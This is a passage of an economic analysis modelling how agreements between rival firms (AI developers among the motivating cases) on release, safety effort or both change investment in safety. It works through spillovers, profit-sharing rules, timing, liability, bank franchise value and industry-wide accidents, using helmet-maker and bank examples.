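Under price competition, the four arrangements rank in the same order as under quantity competition at every γ between 0 and 1. M is highest under deployment coordination, followed by no coordination, full coordination and safety coordination. The three successive comparisons require γ²(8 − 4γ − γ²) > 0, γ(4 − 2γ − γ²) > 0 and γ² > 0, which all hold in this range. Partial coordination at deployment also raises M. If each firm gives weight θ to its rival's profit when it sets its price, M at γ = 0.5 rises from 0.415 at θ = 0 to 0.451 at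 θ = 0.5 and 0.500 at θ = 1.

Under price competition with no coordination, the model has a well-behaved solution only if r exceeds 0.58 at γ = 0.5 and about 1.46 at γ = 0.9.

When products are very similar, safety coordination looks worse under price competition than under quantity competition. At γ = 0.9 with price competition, M is 0.357 without coordination and 0.087 under safety coordination. With quantity competition, M under safety coordination is 0.238. If two nearly identical products improve by the same amount, price competition passes most of the gain to buyers. Firms that choose effort together foresee this, so they choose very little.

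The ranking stays the same when firms choose prices instead of quantities, but some steps of Schinkel and Spiegel's argument no longer hold. The table breaks down the return to the first euro of added value, in thousands of euros at γ = 0.5. In the last two columns, firms choose price instead of output at release.

| Effect | Quantities, no coordination | Quantities, agreement | Prices, no coordination | Prices, agreement |
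|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher value to buyers | 36.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Change in rival's release choice | 2.4 | 5.0 | −2.7 | 0 |
| Change in own release choice | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | −15.0 |
| Total | 38.4 | 45.0 | 37.3 | 45.0 |

At fixed prices, a helmet that is worth €1 more to buyers sells 1,333 more units. The margin on each is €30 if the makers compete on price and €45 if they agree, so the direct effect is larger under the agreement. Under the agreement, the maker then raises its price by 50 cents. Its price is already higher than it would choose alone, so the rise costs it €15,000 and the own-choice effect is negative. The rival's price stays the same, whereas a competing rival would have cut its price by 13 cents. The third condition fails if applied to prices, but the total effect is still larger under the agreement.

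In terms of prices, an agreement that raises margins makes each additional sale more valuable, and a safer product brings in additional sales. The output constraint and the higher margin are two descriptions of the same outcome, so both come to €45,000.

### The classification of strategic investment

*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classifies the ways a firm can use an early investment to influence a competitor's later behaviour, which here is the rival's release choice. The classification depends on whether the investment makes the firm a tougher or softer competitor, and on whether the later choices are strategic substitutes or strategic complements. For a firm that expects its rival to stay in the market, the four cases are as follows.

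| | Later choices are strategic substitutes | Later choices are strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tougher** | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("puppy dog") |
| **Investment makes the firm softer** | Invest less ("lean and hungry") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

"More" and "less" are relative to what the firm would invest if its rival's later choice did not respond. A helmet maker that competes on quantity is a top dog. Its effort leads it to supply more, so its rival supplies less, and the €2,400 it gains from the rival's response is a reason to make extra effort. If it competes on price, it is a puppy dog, because its effort leads the rival to cut its price. That costs the helmet maker about €2,700, which is a reason to make less effort.

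The price case is easy to misclassify. *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999) traces such mistakes to the standard assumption that an investment does not directly change how the rival responds to any given choice by the investor. Suppose a maker with a safer helmet charges more for it. Under that assumption, the rival would raise its price too, because prices are strategic complements, and the investor would be a fat cat.

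That assumption holds for the helmet makers under quantity competition but not under price competition. With prices unchanged, a €1 improvement in one helmet draws buyers away from the other, which alone would lead the rival to cut its price by 25 cents. The first maker also raises its own price by 47 cents, which alone would lead the rival to raise its price by 12 cents, so the net result is the 13-cent cut. Treating the improvement as a €1 fall in cost gives the same answer more directly, because a maker with lower costs cuts its price and the rival responds by cutting its own.

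In Leahy and Neary's general model, when there are no spillovers, rivals' responses encourage research in the usual case of quantity competition and discourage it in the usual case of price competition. *Multimarket Oligopoly* likewise finds that firms facing strategic complements limit their spending on fixed costs for strategic reasons, whereas earlier work emphasised excess capacity. It also warns against equating strategic substitutes with quantity competition and strategic complements with price competition. Quantity competition can produce strategic complements if demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent change in price always changes sales by the same percentage.

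The distinction therefore determines whether a firm that competes at release makes more or less effort because its rival will respond. In the linear model, it does not determine whether an agreement at release raises effort or whether rivals' efforts are strategic substitutes. Under price competition, the cross-effect at γ = 0.5 is −0.166, so the makers' efforts are strategic substitutes even though their prices are strategic complements. A competing rival's response is also a small part of the return to effort, at +€2,400 or −€2,700, while an agreement on output or price adds €6,600 or €7,700 respectively.

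## Spillovers, sharing rules and timing that reverse the ranking

The ranking of the four arrangements assumes that one firm's effort does not benefit its rival's product, that each firm keeps the profit on its own product, and that rivals see each other's effort before release. A real agreement can break any of these assumptions, which may change the ranking.

### When effort also improves the rival's product

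One firm's safety effort often benefits its rivals too. Schinkel and Spiegel mention that buyers may hear that firms in an industry have invested without being sure which ones, and that pressure groups then have less reason to campaign against the industry as a whole. For research, Steen and Sørgard point to workers who take knowledge with them when they change employers. A helmet maker that publishes a better crash test similarly helps its rival.

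If s is the spillover, the share of one firm's effort that also benefits the other's product, the prices become

p₁ = a + v₁ + sv₂ − q₁ − γq₂

p₂ = a + v₂ + sv₁ − q₂ − γq₁

To find out whether safety coordination raises effort, one has to know whether a firm that makes more effort causes its rival to sell more or less. If the firms choose output separately, firm 2 supplies

q₂ = [2(A + v₂ + sv₁) − γ(A + v₁ + sv₂)] / (4 − γ²)

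One more unit of v₁ changes q₂ by (2s − γ)/(4 − γ²). The term 2s comes from the improvement in firm 2's own product, and −γ comes from the stronger competition it faces. Firm 2 earns q₂² before the cost of effort, so it gains if s is above γ/2 and loses if s is below. Firms that choose effort jointly take this gain or loss into account, so they choose more effort than separate firms when s is above γ/2 and less when it is below.

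For the helmets, γ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.25. Without spillovers, €1 of added value at one maker costs its rival €9,600. At s = 0.25, the rival's supply does not change. At s = 0.5, the rival supplies 133 more helmets and gains €9,600.

The threshold stays at γ/2 for any number of firms, as long as all the products are equally close substitutes and every firm joins the agreement. If the firms compete on price, the threshold is somewhat higher, at γ/(2 − γ²), which is 0.29 for the helmets.

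The same threshold determines whether rivals' efforts are strategic complements. Without coordination, one more unit of effort by firm 2 changes firm 1's marginal return by 2(2 − γs)(2s − γ)/(4 − γ²)², which is positive only if s exceeds γ/2. The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for therefore requires large spillovers in this model. With an agreement on output, the spillover at which the helmet makers' efforts become strategic complements is slightly higher, about 0.27.

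### How spillovers reorder the four arrangements

Repeating the earlier derivation with spillovers gives the condition rv = M[A + (1 + s)v], and therefore v = AM/[r − (1 + s)M]. The values of M are:

| Arrangement | M with spillovers |
|---|---|
| Deployment coordination | [2 − γ(1 + s)] / [4(1 − γ²)] |
| No coordination | 2(2 − γs) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ)²] |
| Full coordination | (1 + s) / [2(1 + γ)] |
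| Safety coordination | 2(1 + s) / (2 + γ)² |

Comparing the first and last rows shows that safety coordination produces more effort than deployment coordination if

s > γ(4 + 6γ − γ²) / [8 + 4γ(1 − γ) + γ³]

which is the threshold that Schinkel and Spiegel report. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.37. The next table gives effort per firm at that value of γ, again with A = 1 and r = 2.

| s | Deployment coordination | No coordination | Full coordination | Safety coordination |
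|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.271 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 0.321 | 0.267 | 0.282 | 0.267 |
| 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.259 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 1.000 | 0.889 |

Full coordination always produces more effort than safety coordination, however large the spillover, so safety coordination never ranks first among the four. Schinkel and Spiegel note this, but when they discuss large spillovers they compare safety coordination only with a production cartel and no coordination. Full coordination also produces more effort than deployment coordination once s exceeds γ/(2 − γ), which is 0.33 here.

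All the thresholds fall as the products become less alike:

| γ | Safety coordination passes no coordination | Full coordination passes deployment coordination | Safety coordination passes deployment coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Firms with distinct products take few customers from each other, so even a modest spillover outweighs the harm from competition. At γ = 0.25, deployment coordination adds only about 4 per cent to effort without spillovers, and a spillover of 0.16 is enough to make safety coordination better. An agreement about release is therefore a poor way to obtain more safety from such firms. Deployment coordination works better for firms selling close substitutes, especially if they compete on price. Once γ is above about 0.83, no spillover is large enough for safety coordination to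 overtake it.

Part of the original ranking still holds, since deployment coordination produces more effort than no coordination at every spillover s from 0 to 1. Both values of M fall linearly as s rises, and M is larger under deployment coordination at both ends of the range, so it is also larger everywhere in between. The advantage shrinks as spillovers increase, from 23 per cent without spillovers to 6 per cent with complete spillovers in the example, because a firm whose effort also improves the other product gets less of the joint output in return.

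Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion*, had already reached this conclusion for research that lowers production costs. Their firms choose research separately and then set the prices that a single owner of both products would set. According to Steen and Sørgard, these firms do more research than competing firms at every level of spillover, from none to complete, and at every degree of differentiation short of identical products.

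Steen and Sørgard also describe an exception from Mukherjee (2002), in which two firms do research that may fail. If only one succeeds, it drives the other out and becomes a monopolist. When success is unlikely, an agreement on output can reduce research, probably because the firms then have less to gain from success. A lone winner earns the same monopoly profit with or without an agreement, but firms that both fail earn more with one. Safety work that is unlikely to succeed but decisive if it does may resemble this case more than it resembles a crash-testing programme of adjustable size.

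### The same condition in research on production costs

In the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, effort lowers the cost of making each unit and the products are identical. Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, write out the profit function. If firm 1 cuts costs by x₁, its own unit cost falls by x₁ + sx₂ and its rival's by x₂ + sx₁. When the price falls by one for each unit supplied, as in the helmet market, firm 1 earns

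[A + (2 − s)x₁ + (2s − 1)x₂]² / 9 − rx₁²/2

The rival's research enters firm 1's profit with the coefficient 2s − 1, so it raises that profit if s is above one half and lowers it if s is below one half. Firms that choose research jointly take this effect into account, so they do more research than firms that choose separately exactly when s is above one half.

Cutting unit cost by €1 is equivalent to adding €1 of value, so the model is the same as Schinkel and Spiegel's with γ set to 1. M is 2(2 − s)/9 when firms choose research separately and 2(1 + s)/9 when they choose it jointly. The two values are equal at s = 1/2, which corresponds to γ/2 in Schinkel and Spiegel's model. With A = 1 and r = 2, joint choice lowers research from 0.257 to 0.168 at s = 0.25 and raises it from 0.183 to 0.295 at s = 0.75. If the firms also set output jointly, M is (1 + s)/4, which exceeds the value for separate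 research when s is above 7/17, or about 0.41.

This version suits safety work that buyers never notice but that saves the firm money on every unit, for example through fewer claims or recalls.

Firms may want to coordinate on research whether or not doing so increases the total. Amir and colleagues find that the incentive to form a research cartel is strong when spillovers are close to zero or close to complete, weak in the middle, and absent at exactly one half. An agreement lets firms capture benefits they would otherwise give away when spillovers are complete, and stop spending that mainly cancels out when there are almost none. In the latter case they may even prefer to do no research at all, but never when the spillover exceeds 20 per cent. An industry's enthusiasm for a safety agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether effort will rise.

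Buccella, Fanti and Gori argue in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation* that differentiated products remove the conflict, so that both firms gain from investing even without spillovers. In the model used here, with r = 2 and no spillovers, this holds only if γ is below about 0.88. For closer substitutes, both firms would still earn more by agreeing not to invest.

### Sharing results and coordinating spending

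So far s has been a fixed feature of the industry, but an agreement between firms can change it. Firms might agree to share their test results while each still decides how much to test. They might also jointly decide how much to spend and keep the results to themselves. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) separates these arrangements. As Leahy and Neary explain, the paper uses "R&D cartel" for firms that coordinate spending while spillovers stay the same, and reserves "cooperation" for cases where spillovers become complete.

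The difference is large in the worked example. Suppose there are no spillovers at first and sharing makes them complete. Each product's improvement includes what it gains from the other firm.

| Agreement (γ = 0.5, r = 2) | Effort per firm | Improvement in each product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Share results only | 0.235 | 0.471 |
| Coordinate spending only | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Share results and coordinate spending | 0.889 | 1.778 |

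Coordinating spending without sharing is the worst of these, and doing both is the best by a wide margin. The last row depends heavily on the cost of effort. If r is 4 instead of 2, doing both still nearly doubles effort, from 0.119 to 0.235.

Sharing alone lowers each firm's effort but improves both products, because neither firm has to duplicate all of the other's work. If the products are identical, however, each firm does half as much as it would without sharing, and the products end up exactly as good as before. A drop in spending after firms start to share results is therefore not evidence that their products have become less safe, and firms may have cut spending even if quality is steady.

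Firms may not share their research results unless an agreement obliges them to. Buccella and colleagues divide earlier studies by when firms decide whether to share. In these studies, firms that decide after doing the research keep the results secret, while firms that decide beforehand generally disclose them, although this depends on features such as location and the strength of the spillover. Buccella and colleagues consider secrecy the robust outcome when firms decide separately. A disclosure duty is thus more likely to change firms' behavior if it takes effect before they invest.

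Leahy and Neary point out that, for a given degree of cooperation, sharing does not alter how rivals' later responses affect research. It does change the comparison between cooperating and not cooperating, because the two now have different spillovers. Judging a safety agreement that includes sharing therefore requires comparing effort without the agreement at the old spillover with effort under the agreement at the new one. Using the same value of s for both would understate what the agreement adds.

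### Who gets the gain from more effort

The formula for deployment coordination is undefined for identical products (γ = 1) because it divides by 1 − γ². The joint plan would then give the whole market to whichever firm had the slightly better product, and no firm would agree to that without a rule for dividing the sales or the profit. The choice of rule affects effort even when the products differ.

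Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, studied rules for sharing sales of identical products. In their capacity model, as Steen and Sørgard describe it, production costs nothing, but firms must first pay for capacity. Total sales are 1 minus the price. If capacity costs 0.1 per unit, two competing firms build 0.3 each and use all of it. If they agree on the monopoly price and divide sales in proportion to capacity, each builds 0.625 and sells only 0.25. Each firm pays for unused capacity to try to get a larger share, and both earn less profit than if they had competed.

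Their research model works similarly. Firms first choose how much to cut their costs. They then set output jointly and divide the sales so that both earn the same percentage more than they would have as competitors. A firm with lower costs would have earned more as a competitor, so it gets a larger share. In the notation used here, M is 1/2 under this agreement and 4/9 without it.

If the firms instead agree to split sales equally regardless of what each has spent, M drops to 1/4, because half of the return under the original rule came from gaining a larger share. With A = 1 and r = 2, effort is 0.333 under the original rule, 0.286 without an agreement and 0.143 with equal shares. Matsui (1989), in *Consumer-benefited cartels under strategic capital investment competition*, found the same motive in an earlier model of cost-reducing investment. According to Schinkel and Spiegel's summary,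 firms invest more than they would without collusion if the cartel lets members produce more when they have invested more.

For differentiated products, Schinkel and Spiegel let each firm keep the profit from its own product, so they need no explicit sharing rule. They say that firms can also use side payments, but that none are needed because identical firms make the same effort. That is true in equilibrium, but a firm deciding whether to do more than its rival has to consider what would happen if their efforts differed, and a side payment would matter in that case.

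For example, if only one helmet maker has tested, the other earns €1,125,000 under the output agreement and would earn €1,156,000 by competing. It would therefore do better to leave the agreement, unless it is bound by contract or its partner compensates it. Suppose instead that the makers bargain over their total profit after seeing who has tested, and each receives what it would earn by competing plus half of the extra profit from agreeing. The maker that tested then gets €2,002,500 instead of €2,100,000. Testing is worth €652,500 to it, little more than the €640,000 without an agreement and less than the €700,000 cost, so neither maker tests.

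Schinkel and Spiegel set bargaining aside because it makes their model intractable when firms cannot pay each other. If they can pay each other, the calculation is short. Under the rule just described,

M = 1/[4(1 + γ)] + 1/(4 − γ²)

This exceeds the value without coordination by only γ²/[4(1 + γ)(2 + γ)²]. The agreement still raises effort, but by much less. At γ = 0.75, effort is 0.277 with bargaining and 0.268 without an agreement, compared with 0.556 under an agreement that lets each firm keep its own product's profit. The prediction that an agreement between close rivals will double their safety effort therefore depends on the assumption that each firm keeps that profit.

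The table compares several rules at γ = 0.5 and r = 2, without spillovers.

| How the firms set output and divide profit | Effort per firm |
|---|---|
| Output follows quality, and each firm keeps its own product's profit | 0.333 |
| Output follows quality, and the firms bargain over the total | 0.277 |
| No agreement | 0.271 |
| Output fixed in advance at the competitive level | 0.254 |
| Output fixed in advance at the level with the most joint profit | 0.200 |
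| Output follows quality, and the firms pool profit and split it equally | 0.091 |

In the last row, each firm still pays the full cost of its own effort but receives half of the joint gain. With output fixed at the level that maximizes joint profit, effort is the same as under full coordination.

The case of output fixed at the competitive level comes from Schinkel and Spiegel's analysis of a safeguard for buyers. European competition law can exempt an agreement only if consumers receive a fair share of its benefits, and the Dutch authority read this to mean that buyers must be no worse off. In the model, buyers' surplus depends only on how much the firms supply. If the safeguard binds, the firms must therefore supply as much as they would without the agreement, whatever effort they make. A firm can then no longer use effort to make its rival cut output or to gain a larger quota, so it chooses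 effort v = q*/r, where q* is the competitive output. This is less effort than it would make without any agreement.

An agreement may have no explicit formula for shares. In a model by Osborne and Pitchik (1987), which Steen and Sørgard describe, each firm's share depends on how much damage it could do if the agreement collapsed, so firms build excess capacity to strengthen their threat. Under such bargaining, safety effort would increase a firm's share only if it also helped the firm compete after a collapse. Effort that only protects third parties would not do this, so a firm might gain a larger share by spending the money on capacity instead.

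### What rivals know when they commit

A firm can respond to its rival's effort only if it sees that effort in time. Suppose each firm's effort stays hidden from the other until both have committed to their release plans, but buyers see it when they choose a product. Each firm then takes the release plans as given, so only the direct effect of its effort remains. If the firms set quantities, the first euro of value is worth €36,000 to a competing helmet maker and €30,000 to one with an output agreement, so the agreement lowers effort.

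If the firms set prices, the agreement raises hidden effort because it increases the value of the direct effect from €40,000 to €60,000. The table gives the resulting effort at γ = 0.5, A = 1 and r = 2.

| Release choice and visibility | No coordination | Deployment coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, effort visible to the rival | 0.271 | 0.333 |
| Quantities, effort hidden | 0.250 | 0.200 |
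| Prices, effort visible to the rival | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Prices, effort hidden | 0.286 | 0.500 |

When effort is hidden, coordination can raise or lower investment, depending on whether the partners agree on prices or quantities. A quota stops the improved product from selling more, while a fixed price leaves buyers free to switch to it.

This helps explain why the cartel in Myles and Hashimzade's model invests less. Schinkel and Spiegel attribute the difference from their own finding to timing, since firms in Myles and Hashimzade's model choose price and investment together. Timing alone does not explain the difference in the linear model, because a price agreement with hidden effort raises investment that buyers value. But Myles and Hashimzade's investment can also lower production costs. At a given price, cutting the cost of each unit by a euro saves a firm one euro for every unit it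 sells, and a price agreement reduces the helmet makers' sales from 40,000 to 30,000 each. So if effort mainly saves costs, a cartel that sets prices at the same time invests less. It also invests less if it decides investment as well as price, since that is full coordination. In the linear model M is then 0.333, compared with 0.444 for firms that make both choices separately and simultaneously.

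Timing affects safety coordination in the other direction. Leahy and Neary show that when firms commit to research and release at the same time, they do more research jointly than separately for any spillover above zero. Rivals cannot react to each other's research, so its only effect on them is the benefit that leaks. When release comes later, joint research is higher only if the spillover exceeds a threshold strictly between zero and one. In their linear example with identical products, the threshold is the familiar one half.

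Independent evaluation before release can thus matter for an agreement on output even if it finds nothing wrong, because it lets the partners see each other's effort while they can still adjust the quotas. In the example, effort rises from 0.200 to 0.333 when it becomes visible, but only if the quotas respond to it rather than being permanently fixed.

### Tests to apply to an agreement

The thresholds in this table are for quantity competition. The entries on sharing rules and timing assume no spillovers unless they mention them.

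| Condition | Direction of change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover above γ/2 | Safety coordination raises effort above no coordination | Published methods, staff who change employers, a common reputation, and buyers who rarely switch |
| Spillover above γ/(2 − γ) | Full coordination produces more effort than deployment coordination, and safety coordination does too at a somewhat higher spillover | The same signs, in a stronger form |
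| Firms share results but choose spending separately | Effort per firm falls, while products improve unless they are identical | A duty to disclose without any commitment on spending |
| Success is unlikely and would drive the rival out | Deployment coordination can lower effort | Research with long odds and a decisive payoff |
| Quotas do not respond to effort | Deployment coordination lowers effort | Equal quotas, quotas based on past sales, or a guaranteed volume |
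| Firms bargain over profit after seeing each other's effort | Deployment coordination still raises effort, but only slightly | Compensation for the firm whose output the plan cuts |
| Firms pool profit and split it equally | Effort falls far below no coordination | A common fund or a fixed division of revenue |
| Shares depend on something other than safety | Investment moves towards whatever earns a share | Formulas based on capacity or size |
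| Rivals cannot see effort, and the agreement fixes output | Deployment coordination lowers effort | Secret testing, or quotas settled before any evaluation |
| Rivals cannot see effort, and the agreement fixes price | Effort rises if buyers value it and falls if it only saves costs | Whether a safer product wins customers at the agreed price |

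## Accidents that cost every firm, and harm that buyers do not price

So far, firms have gained from safety effort by earning a higher margin on each helmet. They can also gain in other ways, or not at all. A serious accident may close the firm that caused it, shut down its competitors too, or injure people who never bought the product. The effect of an agreement depends on which of these losses the effort prevents.

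| Who bears the loss | What effort earns the firm | Effect of deployment coordination | Effect of safety coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers, who see the risk | A higher price | More effort | Less effort |
| The firm, which pays damages on each unit | A lower unit cost | More effort | Less effort |
| The firm, which loses its future profit | A better chance of keeping that profit | More effort | No change, or less effort |
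| Every firm in the industry | A better chance that all of them keep their profit | Slightly more effort in most markets | Much more effort in most markets |
| Outsiders, whom nobody compensates | Nothing | No effort, but usually less use | No effort and the same use |

The entries assume that the only spillovers come from a shared accident. One accident can cause several of these losses, in which case each row applies to its own part of the total.

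### Losses on each unit sold

The ranking from the linear model applies if buyers bear the harm and see the risk. It also applies if buyers do not see the risk but courts make the helmet maker pay for head injuries, because effort then lowers the cost of each unit. Schinkel and colleagues write κ for the amount one unit of effort adds to the margin, whether through a higher price or a lower unit cost. The condition for effort becomes rv = κM(A + κv), with the same M, so the ranking of the arrangements stays the same.

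For example, if courts make firms pay for 80 per cent of the harm that effort prevents, κ is 0.8. With A = 1, γ = 0.5 and r = 2, effort is 0.238 under deployment coordination, 0.198 with no coordination, 0.149 under full coordination and 0.143 under safety coordination. Here A is net of the damages a firm would expect to pay per unit if it made no effort.

Firms can also use contracts to set who pays for accidents. In *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020), buyers who benefit more from a product also have more accidents with it. If benefit minus expected harm is lower for buyers who have more accidents, the firm accepts liability and invests efficiently in safety. If it is higher for those buyers, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little, probably because the buyer who is barely willing to buy has few accidents and would pay little for a safer product.

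All of this assumes that effort is mainly a fixed cost, like a testing programme. Most product liability theory instead assumes that safety adds to the cost of every unit, and concludes that competition has no effect on safety. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the standard model. A unit with safety level x costs c(x) to make and causes expected harm h(x). Informed buyers subtract h(x) from what they will pay, or the firm pays h(x) in damages. Either way, the firm does best by minimising c(x) + h(x), however many units it sells.

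Suppose a liner that costs €x per helmet leaves expected harm of 25/(1 + x) euros per helmet. The fourth euro spent on the liner cuts expected harm by €1.25 and the fifth by only €0.83, so the best liner costs about €4. This holds whether a maker sells 30,000 helmets or 40,000, and under all four arrangements. An agreement can therefore change how much crash testing the makers do without changing the liner's thickness.

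Daughety and Reinganum add two qualifications. First, if buyers cannot see the safety level and the firm owes no damages, the firm chooses no safety, and sensible buyers expect this. Second, harm may grow faster than use, as it can with some drugs, foods and losses of privacy. If total harm is h(x)q², a given improvement prevents more harm per unit when the firm sells more. A liable firm that cuts its output by a sixth then gains a sixth less per unit from the improvement, which gives it a reason to make each unit less safe.

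### An accident that closes the firm

A bank that fails usually loses its licence and the profit it would have earned later. Economists call the present value of that profit the bank's franchise value, or charter value. A bank with a higher franchise value has more to lose by gambling with its depositors' money.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turn this into a condition. In each period, a bank sets an interest rate to attract insured deposits, then chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return but pays more if it succeeds. If it fails, the insurer covers the depositors' losses and the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent if

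G ≤ fδV

where G is the extra profit it expects this period from gambling, f is the chance that the gamble fails, V is the franchise value of a prudent bank, and δ is today's value of a euro earned next period.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the role of competition. Prudent lending turns €100 of deposits into €108. The gamble turns the same €100 into €112 nine times out of ten and €60 otherwise. δ is 0.9.

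| | Deposit rate of 2 per cent | Deposit rate of 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from prudent lending | €6.00 | €3.00 |
| Expected yearly profit from gambling | €9.00 | €6.30 |
| Extra profit from gambling (G) | €3.00 | €3.30 |
| Franchise value (V) | €60.00 | €30.00 |
| Expected loss of future profit (fδV) | €5.40 | €2.70 |
| Choice | Prudent | Gamble |

The bank switches to gambling when competition pushes the deposit rate above 4.4 per cent. Higher rates reduce what it can lose, and they also make the gamble slightly more attractive, because a failed bank does not repay its depositors in full.

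Hellmann and colleagues propose that governments cap deposit rates, alongside rules on how much capital banks must hold. A cap limits price competition much as an agreement between the banks would, but the state enforces it. Without enforcement, a bank could offer slightly more than its rivals and gamble with the deposits it attracted. Banks can still compete in other ways under a cap. American banks under rate ceilings opened branches and gave away toasters, which used up part of the franchise value. Capital rules discourage gambling by putting more of the owners' money at risk, but capital is expensive, so the rules also reduce future profit and can make gambling more attractive to a sufficiently patient bank.

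Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether more competition had contributed to the troubles of American banks in the 1980s by lowering their charter values, which led them to hold riskier assets and less capital. Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, and according to Hellmann and colleagues, the results directly linked reforms that increased competition to lower charter values and more failures. *Bank Risk Taking* provides more recent evidence consistent with this, finding that banks with more market power over depositors take significantly less credit risk.

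In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) called the evidence as a whole "mixed" and the theory fragile. Their main objection is that the theory ignores borrowers. A bank with market power also charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks, so the bank's loans become riskier even though it has more to lose. In *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006) compared the two theories using about 2,500 US banks and a panel from 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were also closer to failure, which contradicts the simple franchise-value model.

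These findings weaken the case for deployment coordination less than they might seem to, because concentrated markets differ from competitive ones in many ways, while an agreement changes the prices of an existing set of firms. The reforms Keeley studied are closer to that change. But the point about borrowers applies well beyond banking. If a high price leads customers to use a product more recklessly, a developer's extra care may not reduce accidents.

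Firms can also put more effort into safety and still fail more often. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks with thin margins are closer to failure, so they choose safer loans. More of them fail anyway, because they have less to absorb losses. A fall in effort after an agreement would therefore not prove that failures had become more likely.

Outside banking, a reputation for safety can play the role that a licence plays for a bank. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, find that a firm gains less from maintaining its reputation when competing products become more alike. An agreement that protected profit margins would presumably increase that gain.

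### When the survivor gains

Franchise value explains why a firm protects its own future. The effect of safety coordination also depends on how one firm's accident affects its rival, as a small example can show.

Two firms sell identical products, with A = 12. If they choose output separately, each supplies 4 units and earns 16. If they choose it jointly and share it equally, each supplies 3 units and earns 18. Before release, each firm chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which equals its chance of avoiding an accident that would reduce its profit to zero. Effort costs ce²/2, with c = 40.

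Suppose first that a new firm immediately replaces one that closes, so the rival's profit does not change. Each firm raises its effort, e, until the cost of one more unit, 40e, equals the profit at stake. Effort is 16/40 = 0.40 with no coordination and 18/40 = 0.45 under deployment coordination. Choosing effort jointly does not raise it further, because neither firm's accident affects the other.

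If nobody replaces the closed firm, the survivor has the market to itself and earns 36. Avoiding an accident is then worth more, so effort rises to 0.60 with no coordination and 0.62 under deployment coordination. But each firm now benefits from the other's accidents. Firms that choose effort jointly account for this, and their average effort falls to 0.45 under safety coordination and 0.47 under full coordination. The four arrangements rank in the same order as in the model where buyers pay for safety.

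### An accident that closes the industry

An accident can also hurt the competitors of the firm that caused it. Regulators may ban the product, or customers may stop trusting anyone who sells it. Fudenberg and Koh have studied this kind of shared disaster among AI developers.

Keep the same two firms, but let any accident end the profit of both, and let the chance of no accident be the average of their efforts, (e₁ + e₂)/2. Firm 1 expects to earn

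π(e₁ + e₂)/2 − 20e₁²

where π is its profit if no accident happens. One more unit of effort is worth only π/2 to the firm, so it chooses e = π/80. The other half of the benefit goes to its rival. Firms that choose effort jointly count both halves and choose e = π/40.

| Arrangement | A new firm replaces the closed one | The survivor takes the market | An accident ends both firms' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
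| No coordination | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Deployment coordination | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.225 |
| Safety coordination | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Full coordination | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

In the last column, effort equals the chance of no accident. Deployment coordination lowers the chance of an accident from 80 per cent to 77.5 per cent, and safety coordination lowers it to 60 per cent. Safety coordination has the larger effect because it doubles the return that the firms take into account, while deployment coordination raises the profit at stake by an eighth.

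The gap widens as the number of firms grows. With four firms and the same kind of average, setting output jointly raises each firm's profit by 56 per cent, while choosing effort jointly quadruples the return on effort that firms take into account.

Price competition can reverse this result. If the two firms compete on price with identical products, each earns nothing, so they have no profit that a safety agreement could protect from an accident. Effort is zero both without coordination and under safety coordination, but it is 0.225 under deployment coordination and 0.45 under full coordination.

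Firms share losses in a milder way when buyers cannot tell them apart. In Baniak, Guse and Grajzl (2014), *Producer Liability and Competition Policy When Firms Are Bound by a Common Industry Reputation*, firms share one reputation for safety, and their incentive to take precautions depends on market structure. In the linear model, a shared reputation acts as a complete spillover, which favours safety coordination unless close rivals compete on price.

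### When one careless firm is enough

One firm's care often cannot make up for another's neglect, although averaging their efforts implies that it can. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study firms that invest in protection but remain exposed to each other's failures, beginning with airline security. When the firms are identical, they find two equilibria over a wide range of costs and risks, one in which every firm invests and one in which none does. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* explains the problem with a company whose two divisions can each bankrupt it. Protection costs a division the same whether or not the other exists, but provides less security if the other does.

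The two firms in the example can face the same problem when each decides whether to pay for a safety programme. Suppose a firm without the programme has a 25 per cent chance of an accident, a firm with it has none, and an accident at either firm wipes out both firms' profits. If each firm would earn 16 without an accident, the programme is worth 4 to a firm whose rival has one and 3 to a firm whose rival does not. If the programme costs between 3 and 4, a firm will pay for it only if it expects its rival to do the same.

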